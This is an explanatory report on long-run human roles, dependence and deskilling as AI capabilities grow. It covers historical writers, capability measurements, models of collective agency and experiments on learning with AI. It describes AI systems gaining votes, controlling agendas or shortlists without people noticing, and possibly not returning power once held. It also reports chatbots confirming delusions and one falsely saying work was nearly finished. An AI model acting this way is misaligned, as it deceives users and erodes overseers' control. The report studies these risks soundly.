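# Long-run human roles and dependence as AI capabilities grow

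## The question and the outcomes it distinguishes

Machines have taken over particular human tasks for centuries, and people have mostly moved on to other tasks. The long-run question is what place people would keep if AI systems matched or exceeded them at most tasks and people ran out of other tasks to move on to. The question covers paid work, who makes decisions in firms and governments, and whether people still know how to do the things their lives depend on. It arises even if every AI system behaves exactly as its makers intend, so it is separate from the worry that an AI system might seize power.

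### From Butler's letter to the present

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, raised an early version of this question in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed under the pen name Cellarius in the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people rather than by natural selection, and he expected them to overtake their makers. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", kindly treated and probably better off than before. He thought they would be safe because machines would need people to build, feed and mend them, at least until machines could reproduce, which he considered very remote. He ended with a call to destroy every machine at once, adding that if this was no longer possible, the servitude had already begun and people were "absolutely acquiescent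 in our bondage". It is hard to tell how much of this he meant as satire, but two ideas in the letter still organise the debate. One is that being needed protects people, and the other is that a tool becomes more than a tool once nobody can give it up.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, he argued that the first industrial revolution had replaced muscle and that a second would replace low-level judgement, in the office as much as on the assembly line. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and concluded that anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's terms. He exempted some work, such as the corner grocery, the corner garage and, to some extent,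 farm labour, because it was too small in scale or too varied to repay the cost of the equipment. He expected the new tools to take hold within ten to twenty years and to cause unemployment that would make the 1930s look mild. Much of the automation came without the mass unemployment, so anyone who repeats the argument today needs to explain why this time would differ.

Ten years later Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, defended Butler against people who held that a machine can only give back what its makers put in, and therefore stays under their command. He pointed to draughts programs that beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. He also argued that machines work so fast that people may understand what a machine has done only long after it finishes, when their criticism is useless. Wiener observed that a slave-owner wants intelligence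 and obedience in the same person, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thought the brain would do better than the machine at some level for a long time, though that level might keep shifting upwards. The Marginalian (2019) reprints a later warning from Wiener's book *God & Golem, Inc.*, that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock in which we can lie down".

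In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He saw a more limited role for the computers of his own day, which handled routine calculation quickly and accurately while people supplied the imagination.

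That division lasted a long time. The economist Dani Rodrik wrote in Mint in 2026 that he had clung to the belief that people would come up with ideas and AI would carry them out. He gave it up after his chatbot reframed his research questions unasked, drafted unorthodox policies for a shortage of carers and turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh out loud. He now fears a world in which human thought is "needed less day by day".

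Measurements from late 2026 support him for some kinds of work and not for others. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses their ability as a time horizon, which is the time people need for the tasks that a system completes half of the time. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models now finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well at work that requires judgement. When they designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results inside OpenAI are also lower. Its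 *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its AI agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. At 80% success, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the task length at OpenAI shrinks to about 16 minutes. Progress could also slow, because training works best where a computer can check the answer, and much work offers no such check. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

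### Three outcomes

Suppose that progress does continue. People's position could then change in at least three ways that are worth keeping apart.

*Enhancement* is an outcome in which AI or related technology raises what people can do and they still contribute to the result. A person who presses a button and receives a finished building has gained a building but contributed almost nothing to it, so this is not enhancement.

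*Heavy dependence* is an outcome in which giving up AI would cause people more hardship than they would accept. The definition refers to what people would accept because they can manage without almost anything if they are willing to suffer enough. A town could do without electricity, for example, but few of its residents would agree to it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "enfeeblement" for the extreme form, in which a society loses the knowledge needed to run its own civilisation.

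*Marginalisation* is an outcome in which economies, states and cultures no longer need people, and people lose influence over them. According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes for a general audience, this could happen without a coup as organisations hand over one function after another to AI.

### Three questions that tell them apart

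Three questions, devised for this report, help sort a given case. Other writers divide the subject differently.

- **Agency: do people's choices still decide?** Agency is the capacity of a person or group to set goals and to make choices that affect what happens. Collective agency is the capacity of people together to decide outcomes for their institutions and society.
- **Skill: could people manage without the AI?** The danger here is deskilling, the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it.
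- **Economic role: do others still need what people do?** An economic role is the work people do that others need and will pay for.

| Outcome | Do people's choices still decide? | Could people manage without the AI? | Do others still need what people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Yes | Either | Usually yes |
| Heavy dependence | Either | No | Either |
| Marginalisation | No | Either | No |

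"Either" means that the outcome is compatible with both answers, so a single case can fit more than one row. "Usually" allows for exceptions such as an amateur who composes songs with an AI system for her own pleasure. The system has enhanced what she can do, although nobody needs the songs. In real life, every answer in the table is a matter of degree rather than a plain yes or no.

### A surgeon, a passenger and a pensioner

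For example, a surgeon might use an AI assistant that marks nerves and vessels on a screen and suggests where to cut. She decides whether to follow its suggestions, her patients need her, and if it fails she can finish the operation without it, perhaps more slowly. This is enhancement without heavy dependence. If she had instead trained with the assistant since her first day and never found a nerve without it, her patients might do just as well, but she would lack the skill to operate without it. She would then belong in both the enhancement and heavy dependence rows. Her agency is also less secure than it looks, because if she accepts every suggestion for lack of time to check, she is no longer making the decisions, even though she performs the operation.

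The airline passenger is a harder test, because the table's result for her seems silly at first. She is flying from London to Sydney, cannot fly the aircraft herself, and would find any other way of getting there too slow. If software does the flying, she depends heavily on it, but hardly anyone would call that a misfortune. She chose to travel and can choose differently next year, and the flight does not affect her job at home. Most importantly, there are still pilots and engineers who know how to fly and repair aircraft. If airlines replaced all the pilots with software and the flying schools closed, her day would be the same, but her society would have lost an ability it had before. The question about skill therefore has to specify whose skill it means, because a whole society can be in trouble over losing a skill that no individual passenger missed. Whether heavy dependence is bad, and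 how bad, depends on what happens when the system fails and who can then step in.

The pensioner lives on dividends in a fully automated economy. Nobody needs her work, so she has no economic role. Firms want her custom, but that is different from needing her labour, and her money comes from owning a share of the machines. She could not feed herself or run a power grid without AI, and neither could anyone else she knows, so she is dependent. In private matters she may be freer than most working people are now, since she chooses where she lives and how she spends the day. If her votes in elections and at shareholders' meetings still affect what the economy produces and who receives it, she is not marginalised in the table's terms. If the votes have become a formality, she is marginalised, even if she is as comfortable as Butler's horse and dog.

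Could people whom nobody needs keep a real say for long? Today's pensioners are a poor guide, because they live among workers and taxpayers whom firms and governments cannot do without. By Butler's reasoning, being needed was the only protection people had. Those who think laws and property rights can hold even when people are not needed will expect life in an automated economy to resemble a long retirement. Those who doubt this will expect people's votes, and eventually their dividends, to last only as long as those who control the machines choose to honour them.

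### Overlaps, groups and whole societies

The trained-from-day-one surgeon is an invented case, but the overlap she illustrates has begun to appear in surveys. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing capacity or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The questions were hypothetical, and the answers measure how useful the agents are, not whether the researchers have forgotten how to program. Still, the definition of heavy dependence concerns losses that people refuse to accept, which these answers suggest, and the same researchers are plainly getting more done.

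Outcomes can also differ between groups at the same moment, so a claim such as "AI will enhance people" needs to specify which people. Wiener had already observed that the bulldozer left the pick-and-shovel labourer with nothing to sell while it made the engineer more productive. In the automated economy, the pensioner's neighbour who owned no shares and lived on wages would have lost both his role and his income.

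AI may increase individuals' agency while eroding society's collective agency. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux explains how he and a colleague model that erosion. He also says that using AI has increased his own agency in many ways, since he now builds apps and simulations that he never expected to be able to make. Delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system with or without checking the result, can be sensible for each person who does it. But if millions of people delegate, there may be no person left who decides how society as a whole runs.

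### Scenarios and forecasts

The fully automated economy is a scenario, a consistent account of one possible future that people use to test plans. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, normally with a date and a probability, and events can show it to be wrong. Adding detail makes a scenario more useful, because it gives planners more to test against, but it also makes the scenario less likely to happen. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

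Writers on AI often treat the same event as both a forecast and a scenario. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that the models of the AI company Anthropic had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Many people then brought their predictions forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance that AI systems can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He also used this event as a scenario for testing plans, arguing that a plan is bad if it fails when full automation arrives in 2027 or has no fallback if it doesn't. He worried that some readers were treating the possibility as their baseline.

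The distinction is less clear when a scenario contains numbers. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a curve for the length of task that AI systems would complete. Naam compared the curve with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that it overstated task lengths on real work more than a hundredfold, at 80% success. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that; Naam grants that the scenario's writers had warned of a difference of this kind. The rest of the gap is evidence against the scenario's dates, but it is a much weaker objection to using the scenario to find weak points in a plan. For example, a pension fund can use a scenario of an automated economy to examine whether its members could live on dividends alone, without any view on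 whether or when that economy will arrive.

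## Human agency and who decides

People use the word "agency" for at least four things: having options, choosing among them for one's own reasons, having the choice take effect, and feeling in control. AI can increase one of these while reducing another, so anyone who claims that it raises or lowers human agency has to specify which one they mean.

A nurse with a job offer from another city has options if she could really go or stay. She chooses for her own reasons if she weighs what matters to her and her beliefs about the two jobs are roughly true. If she decides to stay, her choice takes effect as long as her present hospital doesn't close her ward. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells her that the other hospital is going bankrupt, and she turns the offer down. Both options were open, her refusal took effect and she feels in control, but she would have chosen differently if she had known the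 truth. A prisoner may have very few options but a clear view of which he prefers. Someone who presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing may feel in control without affecting anything.

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than seeking a single definition. The capacities include having goals, choosing between actions, planning ahead, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner has several of them to a small degree. The profile is useful because a person can hand over some capacities and keep others. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, sets the destination, while the car works out the route and makes split-second decisions for which there is no time to consult her. The taxi would be useless if she had to specify every turn. But Chai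 and Railton also hold that people lose some control or oversight when a system gains autonomy, which creates risks that simpler tools do not pose.

### When delegation gives agency up

People delegated important decisions long before AI. A man who contests his father's will leaves dozens of them to his lawyer, such as which documents to request and which argument to put first. He still has agency because he chose the goal, the lawyer can achieve things he could not, and he can drop the case or find another lawyer. A man who permanently signs over his affairs to a cousin without reading the document has also made a choice, but he may be unable to make any further decisions about his money.

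These men differ in whether they can take the decision back and whether they understand what they have handed over. A man's legal right to dismiss his lawyer is worth little the night before the trial, or in a town with only one law firm. He must be able to find another lawyer or do the work himself, in time and at a price he can afford. He also needs to know what he has authorised and what a bad result would look like, and to have some way of finding out if things are going wrong, though he does not need to know the law of wills. Otherwise he will never see a reason to dismiss the lawyer.

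Neither prior understanding nor the ability to reverse the decision settles, on its own, whether a person who delegates keeps her agency. A patient under anaesthetic cannot call off her operation, but she agreed to it knowing roughly what the surgeon would do, and it lasts only a few hours. A husband who asks a chatbot to settle every quarrel with his wife could cancel his subscription at any minute, but he has still stopped judging his own marriage. A reasonable rule is that the less a person can take back, the more she needs to understand beforehand, and the narrower and shorter the handover should be. If she hands over an open-ended range of decisions that she can neither follow nor take back, she has given up agency, even if she did so freely.

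People sometimes delegate so that they cannot change their minds. A gambler might have software block every betting site until January, knowing that he will want to lift the block on Saturday night. *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* (Schrage, 2026), an MIT Sloan working paper, builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person is several decision-makers, present and future, who often want different things. Schrage also argues that every delegated action reinforces some human capacities and erodes others. For the gambler, an option to lift the block early would be a defect, because he would use it on Saturday. The block is a mild case because it ends in January, when he can decide again.

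### What users do and what they feel

The largest study of such handovers in real use comes mainly from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. The definition deliberately excludes some things that people worry about. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered, because she doesn't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. Deference alone does not count either, since children rightly defer to their parents.

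A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model graded the potential in the rest from none to severe. Asking whether to send a message right away counted as a mild case of handing over a decision, while outsourcing many decisions across several areas of life was severe.

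Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Severe outsourcing was rarer, both of moral judgements and of personal decisions, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative assumption for a chatbot, 0.076% would be about 76,000 a day. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

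The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once because it did not sound like them. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user taking on someone else's moral judgement. They do not find this reassuring, because a person who has absorbed another's values may never notice, let alone return to the conversation to complain.

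These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The grading model agreed with human raters to within one severity level over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. Small errors also matter more when events are this rare. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would come to 0.05%, or about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first step of the process errs in the opposite direction, since it discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have been graded.

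The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. Users who had adopted a false belief also gave better ratings than average, while those who had acted against their values gave much worse ones, presumably because they had noticed. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covers a whole conversation, not a single reply. Even so, these results are what one would expect if people can feel well served while their reasons get worse. At-risk conversations also became more common over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users, or just which users left ratings.

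Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, asked people directly about their sense of agency. Between April and July 2025, the team studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Participants recorded three experiences with AI in a video diary, then sat for interviews of about two hours, mostly at home or at work. Twelve gave a second interview. Google, which makes a chatbot, funded the study and employed four of its nine authors.

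The chatbot users most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling persisted even after serious errors by the chatbot. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to over 80%, and it had earlier helped her leave a religious cult. People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. People who doubted their own judgement were more likely to defer to the chatbot and to blame themselves when it went wrong.

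Many of the same people feared they were losing something. An American who used AI for data analysis noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Others expected to become dependent later. Few felt that AI had given them more influence over the job market, the government or AI itself, and a German actor said of its effect on society, "I can't stop it".

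Neither study can show whether anyone's agency rose or fell. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations at one company without following users from one conversation to the next. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot tell what a man who sent a break-up message written by Claude would have sent without it. Beacock and colleagues chose enthusiastic early users, relied on self-reports, and did their fieldwork before AI agents were widespread. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow people for months, some with AI and some without, and measure what they decided and whether their decisions took effect.

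### Counting who can decide

The German actor's complaint is about collective agency, and feelings are an even poorer guide to that. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure collective agency with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux's colleague at RAND.

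Their model is based on decisive coalitions, a concept from the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) defines a set of members C as decisive if the group ranks y above x whenever everyone in C prefers y to x, regardless of what the other members prefer. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three are enough.

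Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking over time how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. They describe three routes by which AI can erode human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in a decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which alternatives reach the people who decide.

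Suppose a company has a board of five directors who decide by majority. Any three directors form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to pick three from five, so the board has ten minimal coalitions. The company then gradually replaces directors with AI systems that have full votes. If there are *a* AI directors, the number of all-AI coalitions is the number of ways to pick three from *a*, and the number of all-human coalitions is the number of ways to pick three from 5 − *a*. The rest are mixed.

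| AI directors | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI directors, the three people can still pass anything they agree on, and nothing can pass without at least one of them. With three AI directors, the two people can neither pass a motion on their own nor block one that all the AI directors support. Control therefore changes hands at the third replacement. But the number of all-human three-member coalitions falls most at the first replacement, from ten to four, and only from one to zero at the third, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to when control changes.

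Every case in the table has ten minimal coalitions of three members, so AI enfranchisement shows only in who belongs to them. Disenfranchisement can change their number and size. Suppose instead that two directors leave, software takes over their work and the company abolishes their seats. Any two of the three remaining members form a majority, so the board has three minimal coalitions of two. All three coalitions are entirely human, but fewer people decide.

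Counting the coalitions that could decide a vote leaves out how likely each one is to form. Three copies of the same AI model will probably vote together far more often than three rival systems. It also matters whom an AI director represents. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a possible legislature in which each citizen has a personal AI, trained on their beliefs and preferences, that debates and votes for them and could ask them to vote directly on the issues that matter most to them. That legislature would be almost entirely AI. By the standards that apply to the lawyer, it could still be an exercise of agency, provided that citizens can withdraw their proxies and have some idea how they vote. The second condition is harder to meet, since few citizens would check thousands of votes a year.

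### The power to set the agenda

Agenda control can shift power without changing any number in the table. Suppose the original board of five people must choose between three factory sites, A, B and C. Two directors rank them A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

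An AI system that schedules the votes can now pick the winner. If the board votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C, the factory goes to C. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins. Nobody has cheated, and all ten minimal coalitions are still entirely human. If the directors vote tactically, knowing each other's preferences and thinking one vote ahead, each order produces a different winner from before, but the scheduler can still choose any site.

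Arrow's theorem shows that the board cannot solve this problem with a cleverer voting rule. Suppose a finite group chooses among at least three options, and its rule always gives a consistent ranking, follows unanimous preferences, and compares any two options without regard to the others. Then one member must be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Majority voting has no dictator, but it can rank the options in a circle, which lets the scheduler choose the winner.

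An AI system that controls the shortlist can influence a decision without a circle. Suppose it reads 200 proposals and passes three to the board. The directors may debate those three without knowing that they would all have preferred one the system left out. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest of the three routes, because people do not know about the options they never see.

The model can capture the influence of an AI system that draws up a board's shortlist if the system is counted as part of the decision. Adopting any proposal then requires the AI system and three of the five directors. This gives ten minimal coalitions of four, and the AI system belongs to all of them, so it has a veto. In practice, the veto is hard to recognise because organisation charts don't list the software that screens proposals. A board could check for it by having a person read a random sample of the proposals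 that the AI system rejected.

Human secretaries and civil servants have always had some of this power, but one difference with AI is scale. A biased secretary affects one board, while a single AI model might draw up shortlists for thousands of boards and leave out the same kinds of proposal every time.

### The end state, and keeping a way back

Moon and Boudreaux formally define the end state of this erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), which deals with social choice more generally, describes a similar structure in which a coalition wins exactly when it includes every member of one particular set.

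This condition is not dangerous by itself. A five-person board that requires unanimity meets it, because the only minimal coalition is the whole board and every director has a veto. The danger comes when the single coalition consists of AI systems. Even then, the mathematics does not prove that people could not regain power. Boudreaux gave RAND practical reasons for thinking they could not. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

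For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. These requirements can be met without removing AI systems. For example, on a board of three AI directors and two people, the AI directors can pass a motion alone if three votes are enough. If the rules require four votes, any group that can pass a motion includes at least one person.

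Even a person who belongs to every coalition decides nothing if she only approves what the AI system recommends. Boudreaux worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, so in his own work he writes down his ideas before he asks it anything. He suggests that organisations track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI system's authority is.

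Override rates are hard to interpret. If an AI system is right 99 times out of 100, a careful reviewer who catches every mistake will override it about once in 100 decisions. But there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a given run of 100 contains no mistakes, and then her record will look the same as that of a colleague who approves everything unread. An organisation could tell them apart by deliberately inserting wrong recommendations and seeing who catches them. Review time is easier to measure. A reviewer who has to approve 400 loan applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to make a real decision, even if a rule requires a human to be present.

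Some decisions happen too fast for a person to take part, as when a driverless car brakes for a child. People can then decide only at a higher level, such as which streets the car may use, what counts as safe enough and when to withdraw its licence. A participation threshold for such systems would have to apply to those choices. Competition may also push firms and governments to lower their thresholds, since human approval takes time and their rivals may not wait for it.

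Moon and Boudreaux therefore also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. They argue that this requires keeping the expertise, the institutional knowledge and the means of deliberating together. A hospital, for example, could run a drill in which it allocates beds and staff for a day without its AI system, and record how many extra people it needed and what went wrong. The drill would show whether people had lost too much skill to oversee the AI system, and roughly how hard it would be to remove. It would not show whether AI systems that already held power would give it up, so a hospital has to run its drills while people can still order them.

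## Keeping skills while machines do the work

Suppose a hospital switches off its AI system for a one-day drill and the staff allocate beds badly. The older staff may have forgotten how to do the job. The younger staff may never have learned it, because the system arrived before they did. Or everyone may still be able to do it but give up after an hour of slow, dull work that the system normally finishes in seconds.

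These problems need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that a person once had. In principle, that loss is easy to notice, because the person's earlier results show what they could do, and simple to fix, because they can go back to practising. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results for comparison and no skill to recover. Someone who has lost the will to persist may avoid the practice that would help.

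*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure of deskilling that covers both losing skills and never learning them. It compares the decisions people make alone after repeated use of an algorithm with the decisions they would have made if they had never used it. People are deskilled if their decisions are worse. A trainee can therefore be deskilled even while she improves, if she would have improved faster without the algorithm. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without this exposure, so researchers need a comparison group, and several of the best-known studies lack one.

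### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automating most of a job can make the rest harder. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

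Operators who only watch an automated plant don't practice the skills they need to take it over. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. His knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. Even an expert needs time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

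Monitoring a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some companies make operators keep a log, which doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to make decisions faster and better than he can. At most he can judge whether the results look acceptable.

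Bainbridge feared that the loss of skill would become a problem only with the next generation of operators, because those in the first automated plants had once run them by hand. She based her argument on attention experiments and her knowledge of operators, and did not measure skill falling from year to year. The argument also applies only where a person has to step in. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the ironies she had described persisted.

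### After the assistant is switched off

The operators Bainbridge described already knew their jobs, but people often use chatbots for things they are still learning. Most recent experiments study such learners.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the answer. They then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

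The researchers ran the fractions experiment again with a short test at the start, and then ran a version with reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test first | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
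| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the gaps are statistically significant except the 10% against 7% for skipping. Liu and colleagues recognise that the 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, assuming they could not do fractions, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. As a result, this rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. The test at the start of the second experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank to six points, or about one extra failure over three problems for every five or six people.

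In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the last three problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, though they can hardly have learned fractions from it. The groups probably differed in ways that the short test did not pick up.

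Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. But participants earned the same whether or not they tried, and they had just lost a helpful tool, so some may have skipped because they were annoyed or bored rather than less able to persist. The researchers tested people straight after removing the AI, and say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours, let alone days.

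Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on mathematics with about a thousand Turkish high-school students, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Yao's summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), students who practised with a standard ChatGPT interface earned 48% higher grades in practice but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Students whose version gave hints also earned higher practice grades, and their exam grades did not fall. Their exam grades did not clearly improve either, according to *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026). Because the researchers assigned the versions, this experiment is much better evidence that hints and answers have different effects than the comparison between people who chose how to use GPT-5. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic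 about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software developers learning an unfamiliar Python library scored lower on a quiz afterwards if they had an AI assistant. Yao notes that developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. *Skill tax of AI coding*, a blog post, puts the difference between developers with and without AI at 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI did better than the average person with it. The post counts 52 participants, though *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) lists 64, and some of the patterns of use were each based on only two to four people. The programmer Sean Goedecke thinks people obviously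 learn less when they hand over the problem. He objects to the finding that AI did not make the developers faster, on the grounds that half of them spent their time retyping the AI's code.

### People who learned more with AI

Other experiments suggest instead that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, that group scored 6.7 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later the gap was still 5.1 points.

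These students differed from those in the fractions experiments in at least two ways. They knew that their payment depended on how well they did, and they had some reason to understand the subject, because ChatGPT could write the essay for them but could not take the test. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Most of those who used ChatGPT asked it to explain things. About a third of the users mainly had it do the work. They produced better essays with it, but when they wrote alone a week later, their essays were no better than other students'.

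Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with an AI tutor built for teaching than they did in interactive classes. Workers can also retain what an assistant has shown them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied a call centre where an AI assistant helped novices and less skilled workers most. Yao reports that when the assistant broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which AI users did no worse than others once the assistant was gone, and less educated participants did slightly better. But participants answered questions about the task they had just finished, so the experiment measured what they remembered, not whether they could do a new task alone.

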